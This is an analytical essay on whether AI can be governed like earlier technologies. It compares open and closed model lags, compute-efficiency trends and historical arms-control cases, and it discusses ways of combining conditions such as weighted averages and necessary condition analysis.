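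Other comparisons give a similar range. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, since testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, though the best closed model was nine points ahead by then. Overall, the lag seems to be between four months and a year, at least for general ability.

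These figures were collected while developers were mostly free to publish their weights, so they do not show what a ban on publishing would achieve. But such a ban would need Chinese support, because the highest-scoring open models in Epoch's data include Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, both from Chinese companies. American officials had the same problem with foreign suppliers of encryption.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

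Developers keep finding better algorithms, network designs and training data, so a newer model can match an older one with fewer FLOP. Some estimates put the gain in efficiency at about 3 times a year, others at about 6, and the highest at 16 to 60.

These rates have very different consequences. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(*r*) years. When *r* is 3, that is 1 ÷ 0.48, or about 2.1 years.

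| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a tenfold fall | Years until a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If the computation needed fell tenfold, the developer of the 200-megawatt training run described earlier could reach the same ability in the same time with 14,500 chips and 20 megawatts. If it fell a hundredfold, 1,450 chips and 2 megawatts would be enough, and an inspector would struggle to tell that site from thousands of ordinary data centres. The hundredfold fall would take about four years at the lowest rate and a little over one at the highest, and faster chips would make such a small site possible sooner. Officials could keep lowering the FLOP threshold at which their rules apply, but each reduction would give them more developers to inspect.

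The estimates differ partly because some people count only better training algorithms, while others get a higher figure by counting everything that helps a latecomer, including distillation from stronger models.

Two comparisons from Epoch AI's data show how much this matters. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, outscored the original GPT-4 after 21 months with about a sixth of the estimated compute. That is close to the saving expected if efficiency tripled each year, although DeepSeek-V3 also scored seven points higher, so the true gain was larger. DeepSeek's R1, in its May 2025 version, matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, with about an eighth of the compute. At the same yearly rate this should have taken nearly two years, but it took three months. Algorithms are unlikely to have improved eightfold in that time. DeepSeek may have used compute more efficiently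 than Anthropic from the start, or benefited from distillation or from tuning for the tests. The highest estimates may therefore be a better guide to how fast followers catch up than to how fast algorithms improve.

### Why an export cartel may not hold

In their AI Frontiers essay, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn use several of these points to argue against applying the nuclear non-proliferation framework to AI. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, whose members supply countries that want nuclear energy and refuse those that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

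Horowitz and Kahn find nothing in AI that meets this test. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already brought advanced ones into China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker chips. Restrictions speed this up by creating a market for substitutes. In their view, export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and its government has to decide how to use that time.

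They also argue that nuclear weapons and AI have different kinds of strategic value. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so what matters is whether it has one. AI is more like the combustion engine, in that better versions are worth more but older ones remain useful. If open models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military tasks, a government that controls only the best models and chips will miss most of the uses that matter. The comparison also supports the other side a little, because a country that keeps its rivals a generation behind gains something even though they still have AI.

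The essay is less convincing about the danger of AI. Horowitz and Kahn are unsure whether AI would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. They also note that having more physics PhDs makes it easier for a country to build such weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees as weapons. But copying a model takes very little time compared with the years it takes to train a physicist.

Horowitz and Kahn are pessimistic about limiting who may have AI but fairly optimistic about rules for how people build and use it. They recommend safety standards and agreements on use, with models such as the American Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) had earlier also rejected the nuclear model.

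### Does it help to control only the newest models?

Optimists can accept most of this evidence and still defend controls on the most advanced models. A leading company with ten times as many chips as its rivals can use the same improved algorithms to build more capable models than they can, so the newest abilities can stay with a few companies while older ones spread. If the worst dangers appear first in the most capable models, rules for those companies would cover the dangers while they are new and poorly understood.

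This reply works well for some dangers. In a military contest, an advantage depends on having better AI than the opponent. If a model becomes too capable for its own developers to control, the first such model will probably also come from a frontier developer.

Pessimists answer that many other harms require only a certain level of ability, which older leading models may already have reached. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers does not lose that ability when a better model comes out. Even some opponents of the 2026 export controls accept part of this argument. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the policy of denying AI to rivals flawed, but concedes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. Once a model that capable is openly released, users can remove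 the safeguards.

Training open models of this kind also takes far less compute than the frontier runs that inspectors would look for. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the same assumptions as before, that is about 1,700 chips running for 100 days and drawing a little over 2 megawatts, not counting earlier experiments. The model came out less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5 as its flagship, and its score was within the margin of error of GPT-5's. A system designed to find 200-megawatt clusters would probably have missed this training run.

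The hardware needed to run the largest open models still limits who can misuse them, but falling costs weaken this protection too. The two sides mainly disagree about how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If that level is well above today's open models, controls on frontier models can limit dangerous abilities to a few actors for a while. If open models have already reached it, those controls can only help with dangers that have yet to appear.

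## When have past attempts to restrain a technology worked?

The histories of nuclear weapons and encryption suggest opposite answers, and two cases aren't enough to show which circumstances made the difference. Several researchers have therefore compared larger sets of technologies. Most of this work concerns weapons, because states have made written promises about them and later wars have shown whether those promises were kept.

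### A count of arms control

Scharre and Lamberth's survey is the broadest. They call an attempt successful if it restrained which weapons states developed, how many they built, where they deployed them or how they used them. By this definition, a treaty that everyone signs but nobody obeys has failed. Restraint can also succeed without a treaty, as when Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers they caught with one. Success comes in degrees, since even the bans on chemical and biological weapons have had violators.

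Their explanation, described earlier, is that control is most likely to work when it is both desirable and feasible. They weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make almost no difference.

The legal scholar Sean Watts names five factors, besides effectiveness, that affect whether a weapon can be regulated. States resist rules on weapons that they already deploy widely or that cause wounds army doctors know how to treat. Public notoriety makes a weapon easier to regulate. Novelty has sometimes helped regulation and sometimes hindered it. Powerful states often try to ban weapons that disrupt the existing order, but Watts thinks they rarely succeed.

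Rebecca Crootof identifies eight factors that affect whether an outright ban on a weapon works. A ban is more likely to work if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, if it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, if the ban's wording is narrow and clear, and if an earlier treaty already covers something similar. Public campaigns also help, though she calls this factor "far from decisive". A ban is less likely to work if the weapon is militarily useful or if no other weapon can do the same job. It also matters how many countries support the ban and which ones, because a treaty that most of the world has ratified achieves little if the states that make the weapon stay out.

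An appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's study rates 44 attempts, from ancient India to 2011.

| Outcome | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Blinding lasers, weapons in Antarctica |
| Generally or largely successful | 9 | Chemical weapons, spread of nuclear weapons |
| Overtaken by technology but kept in spirit | 1 | Small exploding projectiles |
| Mixed, or some success | 3 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
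| Short-lived | 3 | Size of navies between the world wars |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarine warfare |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

Twenty-five of the 41 attempts with a known outcome worked at least fairly well. That is better than arms control's reputation suggests, but the total somewhat overstates how well restraint has worked. Four of the successes kept weapons off the moon, the seabed and Antarctica and out of orbit, where few states badly wanted them, and chemical weapons appear in several rows. The ratings also date from 2022. Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty against land mines.

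The type of rule seems to matter. Thirteen plain bans on using a weapon have a known outcome, and eight of them worked at least fairly well. The three rules that allowed a weapon but regulated its use each had mixed results at best.

### Four contrasting cases

In the early 1990s, lasers were becoming good enough to blind soldiers permanently. States banned such weapons in 1995, before armies had adopted them, and no army has fielded one since, although many could. The ban covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which take people out of the fight by blinding them temporarily. The ban therefore seems to have worked because armies gave up little by accepting it. Its weakness is that it depends on the designer's intent. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that if lasers built for other purposes began to blind people by accident in a war, deliberate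 blinding would soon follow.

In submarine warfare, states had to give up far more to obey the rules. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and to get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its only protection, and it had no room for the crew. German captains mostly obeyed at first in 1914. But Britain had armed its merchant ships, told their captains to fire on submarines that seemed hostile, and was blockading Germany. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. Germany held back for a time after American protests, then abandoned restraint in January 1917. States reaffirmed the old rules in 1930 and 1936, but the rules collapsed again in World War II. Restraint failed mainly because the forgone benefit was high. Poor separability made it worse, because a merchant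 ship with guns and a radio was no longer clearly civilian. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban on submarines might have held, but states had rejected one in 1899 and again in the early 1920s.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined, but because compliance was hard to verify, it was able to run a secret programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities, some of it ready for use in long-range missiles. Other governments learned the programme's true scale only when two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Scharre and Lamberth still rate the convention "generally successful, with some exceptions",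 which is a fair description of most members but less reassuring given that one exception was a superpower.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists had warned that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The treaty at first required industrial countries to halve their production over about a decade, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes were on the way, so manufacturers could still sell refrigerators. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, gave poorer countries extra time and set up a fund to help them pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has joined. In the 2010s scientists detected new production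 of a banned CFC from air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The substitutes were probably decisive. But there were also few producers, the danger was shared (and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole made it vivid), and anyone could measure the pollutant, so this case can't show how much each condition contributed.

### Technologies that people left alone

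Governments and companies have also dropped technologies for their own reasons, without a treaty. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many still need much more analysis. He described some of them in an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network that might have become a Soviet internet.

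Maas argues that restraint looks rarer than it was because people seldom remember weapons that nobody built. He also warns that the motives for abandoning them differed. In some cases officials thought the technology wouldn't work or would cost too much, and in others one department won a dispute with another. He finds only a few cases in which worries about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion seem to have been decisive. Only those few cancelled projects provide much evidence about whether people will turn down a technology they believe would work.

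AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition to avoid this problem. In its *resisted technological temptations project*, the group looks for cases in which people had a large, concrete incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others, or because of ethical concerns. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three candidates: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine (Korzekwa 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*).

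Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper air to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone by not doing it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. If that is even roughly right, people can hold back from a technology even when its benefits would be enormous. But these benefits would be spread over the whole world, and no company could collect more than a tiny share of them. Nuclear power is a closer match for a commercial technology. American regulators kept adding safety requirements until new reactors became very expensive, and for decades after the late 1970s utilities started almost none. But utilities could burn coal and gas instead, so they lost much less than the value of the electricity the reactors would have produced.

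### What happened when states cheated

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when members of five security arrangements broke or undermined the rules.

| Arrangement | Problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections by the IAEA | Iran's secret nuclear programme | An opposition group exposed it in 2002. Sanctions led to a deal in 2015, which the United States left in 2018 |
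| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | Russia halted inspections in 2022 | Both sides promised to respect the numerical limits, but could no longer check them properly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Members suspended some of its rights in 2021, while Russia protected it at the UN Security Council |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists | Every decision needs consensus, and no procedure exists for expelling a member |
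| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet Biopreparat programme | It continued until after the first defector exposed it |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an agreement needs strong verification. The table also suggests that exposing violations can depend on insiders. Iran and the Soviet Union ran the two large secret programmes, and in both cases people with inside information raised the alarm before any inspector did. Inspectors still mattered in Iran because they could confirm the story and give the Security Council grounds for sanctions. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. In 1991 its members set up an expert group to study ways to check compliance, but the United States rejected the resulting plan in 2001. American officials worried about commercial secrets and said a country could still hide work in laboratories it did not have to declare.

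Finding a violation did not guarantee that anyone would stop it. When they find a serious breach, the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate can only report it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

### The evidence for each condition

The condition with the strongest support is that giving up the technology means giving up little benefit. Two popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians, in 1097 and 1139, but European armies used them widely by the end of the twelfth century. States have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible but also far more useful. Yet some bans on useful weapons have held, so a benefit can evidently be real and still be small enough to give up. Gas is useful because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Expanding bullets are so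 good at stopping people that police forces use them, but armies have generally obeyed a ban on them since 1899.

The bombing of cities in the Second World War shows what happens without separability. Britain and Germany both began by trying to spare each other's civilians while bombing military targets, many of which were in or near cities. On 24 August 1940 several German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Yet neither side used gas against the other. The economist Thomas Schelling thought the simplicity of "no gas" made the difference, because "some gas" would have raised endless questions about how much and where. But the Chemical Weapons Convention works fairly well even though many of the chemicals have peaceful uses. States can also sometimes draw a clear line around the user when they can't draw one around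 the object, as the bullet ban does by forbidding soldiers to use ammunition that police officers may use.

Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, is the best evidence that restraint depends on being able to verify compliance. The 1899 bullet ban and the 1925 protocol against gas are the best evidence against this, since both largely held in the Second World War without inspectors. The difference is probably that soldiers can tell when they are attacked with gas, while outsiders can't see what a secret laboratory makes. Rules about use may therefore need less formal checking than rules about possession. Visible violations also invite retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led to violations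 by the other.

It helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on very complicated limits that few countries had the relevant capabilities. Their treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles later collapsed, partly because other countries had become a concern: North Korea and Iran for the Americans, and China for the Russians. But large groups can sometimes agree too, as the chemical weapons treaty has 193 members. Agreements between a few countries can also fail. Five powers limited their navies in 1922, and the system failed 14 years later when Japan, which had long resented its smaller share, refused to renew it.

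The best early example of a physical chokepoint is Japan's control of gunmaking. In 1607 the government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city. It soon put them on salaries whether or not they made guns, and bought only a few hundred guns a year. Firearms almost disappeared from Japanese warfare for some 250 years. The arrangement also depended on peace at home and the absence of foreign attack, and it ended after American warships arrived in 1853. More recently, a 1987 agreement to restrict missile exports has struggled to limit the spread of drones, which many countries can build. The ban on poison gas suggests that a chokepoint isn't always necessary, because states have mostly refrained from using gas although any country with a chemical industry can make it. A chokepoint seems to matter most for stopping others from getting a technology, and much less for restraining its use once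 everyone has it.

A shared perception of danger clearly helped the Montreal Protocol, but on its own it has often failed to restrain a technology. Knights and kings hated the crossbow but still hired crossbowmen. The League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians in 1938, but in the war that began a year later, air forces burned dozens of cities. Fear of a weapon can lead states to negotiate, but it also gives states that distrust one another a reason to build the weapon first.

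### From weapons to AI

Scharre and Lamberth apply this record only to military uses of AI, not to chatbots or companies' training runs. They think a ban on all military AI would be as unrealistic as a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, because the technology is too broad and people don't agree on what counts as AI. Narrower bans seem possible to them, like the restrictions states placed on exploding bullets and poison gas without trying to stop the spread of chemistry.

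Such bans would be hard to verify. A missile guided by AI can look exactly like an older one, and a state that passed an inspection could install forbidden software the next day. One proposal is to write rules about things that outsiders can see. States that feared swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they ran. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they limited whole classes of missile instead of trying to find out which ones carried nuclear warheads. Other rules could govern how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels.

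Governments could also restrict chips. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth were unsure how long AI developers would keep spending so heavily on compute. In a 2023 article they called limits on large-scale compute a "particularly attractive approach", since anyone evading them would need so many chips that even a system that missed some could work. Because trained models can still leak, as Meta's LLaMA did, they thought governments might also need export controls on models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

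Two pieces of their advice are hard to combine. They recommend that bans on new technologies refer to intent, as the laser ban does, because technical limits go out of date. But they also say that states need something observable to check, and nobody can observe the intent behind a general-purpose model. Inspectors can at least try to check whether a model exceeds a FLOP threshold, but better algorithms make the threshold obsolete.

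Wasil and colleagues consider international agreements on advanced AI in general, beyond its military uses. They suggest that the United States and China could borrow from the START treaties, which let each side inspect the other, and that a wider agreement could give the leading AI countries more say. They would offer members a share in the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with civilian nuclear technology, and they mention chips that could alert an authority when they detect forbidden code. They expect governments to accept more intrusive checks only if they see greater danger.

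Maas is more hopeful about restraining technology in general than about restraining AI. States and companies found it easier to drop a technology when it took a long time to develop, with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are weak or missing in AI, whose developers can sell each model while they work on the next. He regards restraint as a backup strategy that governments should study.

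## Do favourable conditions add up, or can one missing condition be fatal?

Most of the six conditions have helped people restrain a technology, but most have also been missing from some attempt that worked. It is therefore unclear how to judge a technology like AI, which meets only some of them. Optimists often argue as if AI's scarce chips and few large developers could make up for its commercial value. Horowitz and Kahn consider the lack of a lasting chokepoint enough reason to reject the nuclear model. People who reason in these two ways can agree on every fact about AI and still reach opposite verdicts.

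### Three ways to combine ratings

Suppose an analyst rates a technology on each condition from 0 to 1, where a higher rating always favours control. A rating near 1 for low forgone benefit, for example, means that actors would give up almost nothing. Call the six ratings x₁ to x₆. She could turn them into a verdict in any of these ways:

- Weighted average: she gives each condition a weight, w, for its importance and calculates (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆). High ratings make up for low ones.
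- Minimum, or weakest link: her score is min(x₁, x₂, …, x₆), the lowest of the six ratings. The other five make no difference.
- Yes-or-no test: she decides which conditions are necessary and sets a threshold, t, for each. Control is possible only if xᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every condition i on her list. A technology that passes may still prove ungovernable, because she has only checked for things that would rule control out.

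The ratings in this table are invented for illustration. They apply to an ambitious aim, such as keeping a technology away from most states and firms.

| Condition | Nuclear technology | Cryptography | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chokepoint | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Few capable actors | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Verifiability | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Low forgone benefit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shared perception of danger | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
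| Separability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average, with equal weights | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

AI's average rating is nearly midway between those of nuclear technology and cryptography. Its minimum rating is the same as cryptography's, even though AI rates higher on five of the six conditions. The result of the yes-or-no test depends on which conditions the analyst considers necessary. If she considers all six necessary and sets every threshold at 0.5, nuclear technology passes, while AI fails on verifiability, forgone benefit and separability. (With one threshold for all six, this is the same as testing whether the minimum reaches it.) If she considers only a chokepoint and a small number of actors necessary, AI passes.

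The weights can matter as much as the rule. Suppose she calls a technology governable if its weighted average is at least 0.5.

| Weights | Nuclear technology | Cryptography | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Chokepoint and few actors count triple | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Forgone benefit and separability count triple | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Nuclear technology always passes and cryptography always fails. Only AI's result changes, because its ratings are so uneven. An optimist who gives the most weight to chips and a pessimist who gives the most weight to commercial value could fill in the first table identically and still disagree about whether AI passes.

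The rules also lead to different advice. Suppose governments somehow raised AI's ratings for chokepoint and few actors to 1. The plain average would rise from 0.42 to 0.53, enough to pass. The minimum would stay at 0.1, so by that rule they would have wasted their effort. They should instead have reduced what people give up by accepting limits, though that could raise the minimum only to 0.2, the rating for separability.

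### When simple sums work well

The best-known defence of adding up comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) found that formulas that add up weighted factors usually predicted better than experts did, even when the formulas were "improper". An improper formula is one whose weights were not chosen to fit the data as well as possible, but came from intuition, for example, or from counting every factor equally.

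In one example, he tried to predict how teachers would later rate 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, using each student's admission test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, though he could compare only 23 of the students. Predictions using weights fitted to one part of the data and tested on another reached 0.38. When he put the three measures on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was 0.48. Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies he summarised. Four of those studies also tested fitted weights on new cases, and equal weights did better in three of them.

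Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did. We might likewise trust an AI policy expert on whether inspectors can find a data centre, but less on whether AI as a whole can be governed.

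Equal weights also suit a subject with few cases. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per factor before they do better than equal weights, so six conditions would require 90 to 120 cases. Scharre and Lamberth's survey of arms control has only 44. Moderate changes in the weights also often make little difference. If two factors are unrelated, a score that counts one double has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the other double.

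All this depends on what Dawes calls a "conditionally monotone" relationship, in which a higher value on each factor goes with a better outcome, whatever the values of the other factors. The outcome does not have to be a simple sum of the factors. In one experiment, researchers assigned each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness together in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, because increasing any of them always raised the value.

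Adding up factors works much less well when one of them helps in some circumstances and hurts in others, because no single weight can be right for it. Shared fear of a weapon may be such a factor, since it can lead to either negotiation or an arms race.

Dawes's evidence also supports rankings better than verdicts. Two critics objected that correlations don't measure the harm of admitting the wrong student or misdiagnosing a patient. He replied that most social decisions are choices of the best among several options, for which a good ranking is enough. This defence works for the claim that AI is harder to govern than nuclear technology and easier than cryptography, which holds for all three sets of weights in the second table. It doesn't help decide whether AI can be governed, because a ranking doesn't show how high a score is needed.

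He describes one dispute that was settled despite a disagreement about weights. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil-liberties groups objected. While policymakers argued over particular bullets, two researchers asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Since the policymakers could not agree which of these mattered most, the researchers counted all three equally. They found a bullet that did better than the existing one on every measure, and the city council accepted it.

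People arguing about AI could copy this procedure and agree on the ratings before they discuss the weights. This would probably not settle their disagreement as easily, because almost any weights would have favoured the new bullet over the old one, whereas the verdict on AI depends on the weights chosen.

### When one failure is enough

In a weighted average, strength in one condition can always make up for weakness in another. Dul (2016), a management scholar, argues in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* that researchers often believe the opposite but test it the wrong way. They write that something is "necessary but not sufficient" for success, then check only whether more of it goes with more success on average. He gives the example of a car with an empty fuel tank, which will not move however good the engine is. People in the AI debate rarely say outright that they are claiming a condition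 is necessary, but their wording can show it. ERIM's *Chapter 2 Theory*, part of an online guide to Dul's method from a research institute in Rotterdam, lists "crucial", "prerequisite" and "bottleneck" among the signs.

Following the political scientist Gary Goertz, Dul suggests that multiplication expresses necessity better than addition. The outcome is then x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × …, where each x is the rating of one condition. If any rating is zero, the outcome is zero. But if all the ratings are above zero, one condition can still make up for another, since doubling one rating cancels out halving another.

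The minimum does not allow this, and fuzzy-set theory provides a logical argument for using it. In that theory, a case can belong to a category to some degree between 0 and 1, so a country might be 0.75 democratic. In *Set Relations in Social Research*, Ragin defines a condition as necessary if no case has more of the outcome (y) than of the condition (x), or y ≤ x. If all six conditions are necessary, y cannot be greater than the lowest of them. That is also why fuzzy-set researchers normally score a combination of conditions by its weakest member.

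The minimum is therefore only an upper limit on governability. On the invented ratings, AI's governability could be at most 0.1, while nuclear technology's could be anything up to 0.6. The argument also requires a rating of 0.6 to mean something comparable for a condition and for the outcome, which would be very hard to establish for a condition like separability.

Real data usually contain exceptions, so Ragin measures how close a condition comes to being necessary. For each case, he takes the lower of x and y, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the y values. The result, which he calls consistency, is 1 if there are no exceptions. It falls slightly for small exceptions and sharply for large ones. With yes-or-no data, it is the share of successes that had the condition.

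Dul's example of such data comes from the 342 applicants to Berkeley's graduate sociology programme in 2009. The condition is a score of at least 620 on the mathematical part of the entrance test.

| | Below 620 | 620 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 1 | 34 |
| Rejected | 98 | 209 |

Of the 35 people admitted, 34 had the score, which gives a consistency of 0.97. The exception was a student whose mathematical ability a faculty member had vouched for. So the score was nearly necessary but far from sufficient, since only 14% of those who had it got in.

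Only the top-left cell can count against the claim that the score was necessary, because refuting a claim of necessity requires finding a success without the condition. The 209 people who had the score and were rejected are irrelevant to that claim. Similarly, a treaty that failed even though inspectors could verify compliance does not show that verification is unnecessary.

A condition can pass this test and still be trivial, meaning that it is always present and so can't explain why some attempts succeed and others fail. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for negotiating an arms treaty, but it is present in failed negotiations too. Goertz (2006), in *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*, proposed a way to measure trivialness, for which he credits a comment of Ragin's. Ragin uses a measure called coverage, the share of cases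 meeting the condition that also have the outcome. At Berkeley, this was 34 out of 243, or 0.14. Low coverage can mean that nearly everyone meets the condition, or just that success also requires much else. The score was not trivial at Berkeley, because 99 of the 342 applicants lacked it.

The weakest-link rule is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a technology deserves 0.5 on all six conditions, but the analyst errs by 0.2 on each, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Her average will tend to be near 0.5, but her minimum will be 0.3 unless she errs upwards all six times, which has a probability of 1 in 64. Adding conditions can lower the minimum but never raise it, so someone who wants a pessimistic result need only keep adding them. Anyone who uses this rule should therefore have separate evidence that each condition is necessary.

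Dul suggests checking for missing necessary conditions before adding conditions up. If none are missing, a weighted sum can show which improvements would help most.

### Do great powers give up weapons that they cannot replace?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. A substitute reduces what a state gives up, so they are in effect saying that giving up little is a necessary condition for great powers to limit themselves. Smaller states have accepted stricter limits, partly because a great power can offer to protect them. If they are right, AI's low rating on this condition matters more than its good rating on chips, at least for a treaty that would stop the United States and China from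 developing AI for military use.

They explain why three treaties that look like exceptions are not:

- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them and that nuclear weapons could replace. British analysts wrote at the time that germs had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb".
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricted where states could put weapons, not what they could develop, and the superpowers had largely given up on weapons in space by then.
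- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

To refute the claim, a critic would need an example of a restriction that major powers accepted and kept, on a technology they considered powerful and could not easily replace. The paper lists three more candidates among the treaties at its end but does not examine them as possible exceptions.

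The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is probably not a counterexample, since armies still had explosives and the largest powers still had nuclear weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is probably not one either, since the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles launched from land but kept similar ones on ships and aircraft, as well as long-range missiles. But both treaties provided for inspections on the territory of major powers, which casts doubt on the paper's related statement that these powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring.

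The hardest case for the claim is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, yet five major powers agreed to scrap some and stop building new ones for years. A defender could reply that navies turned to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, or that the treaty capped the number of battleships without ending their development.

These replies are reasonable, but they make the claim harder to refute. If a cruiser counts as a substitute for a battleship, nearly every weapon has a substitute, and the condition becomes almost as trivial as oxygen. It would also be circular to argue that a weapon cannot have mattered much because states agreed to give it up. In a fairer test, independent experts would judge each weapon's value and its substitutes using only documents from before the treaty. By that standard, the British view of biological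 weapons is good evidence, but the view of missile defences is weaker because the paper takes it from an article published in 2022.

The secret Soviet programme Biopreparat complicates even the biological case. Soviet leaders had the megaton bomb and still spent heavily on biological weapons, so they evidently did not think the bomb fully replaced them. This doesn't refute the claim, because a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. On balance, the claim is still useful as a warning about ambitious treaties, although it rests on few cases and its key terms are loosely defined. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say that the lack of a precedent does not make such a treaty impossible, since there is no precedent for "intelligent" technology either.

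### Weaker aims need less

A condition may be necessary for an ambitious aim but not for a modest one. Dul's method allows for this by identifying what level of a condition each level of success requires. In one set of data on employees, he puts ambition and sales ability on scales from 0 to 100 and estimates that the highest level of sales ability required an ambition score of about 67. A sales ability of 50 required an ambition score of only 4, and at 40 or below there was no minimum.

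Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. They have no substitute, and the superpowers capped the number they deployed but never agreed to give them up. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that once each side could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead added little. A cap therefore denied each side only a few more warheads that it hardly needed, whereas abolition would have taken away its deterrent.

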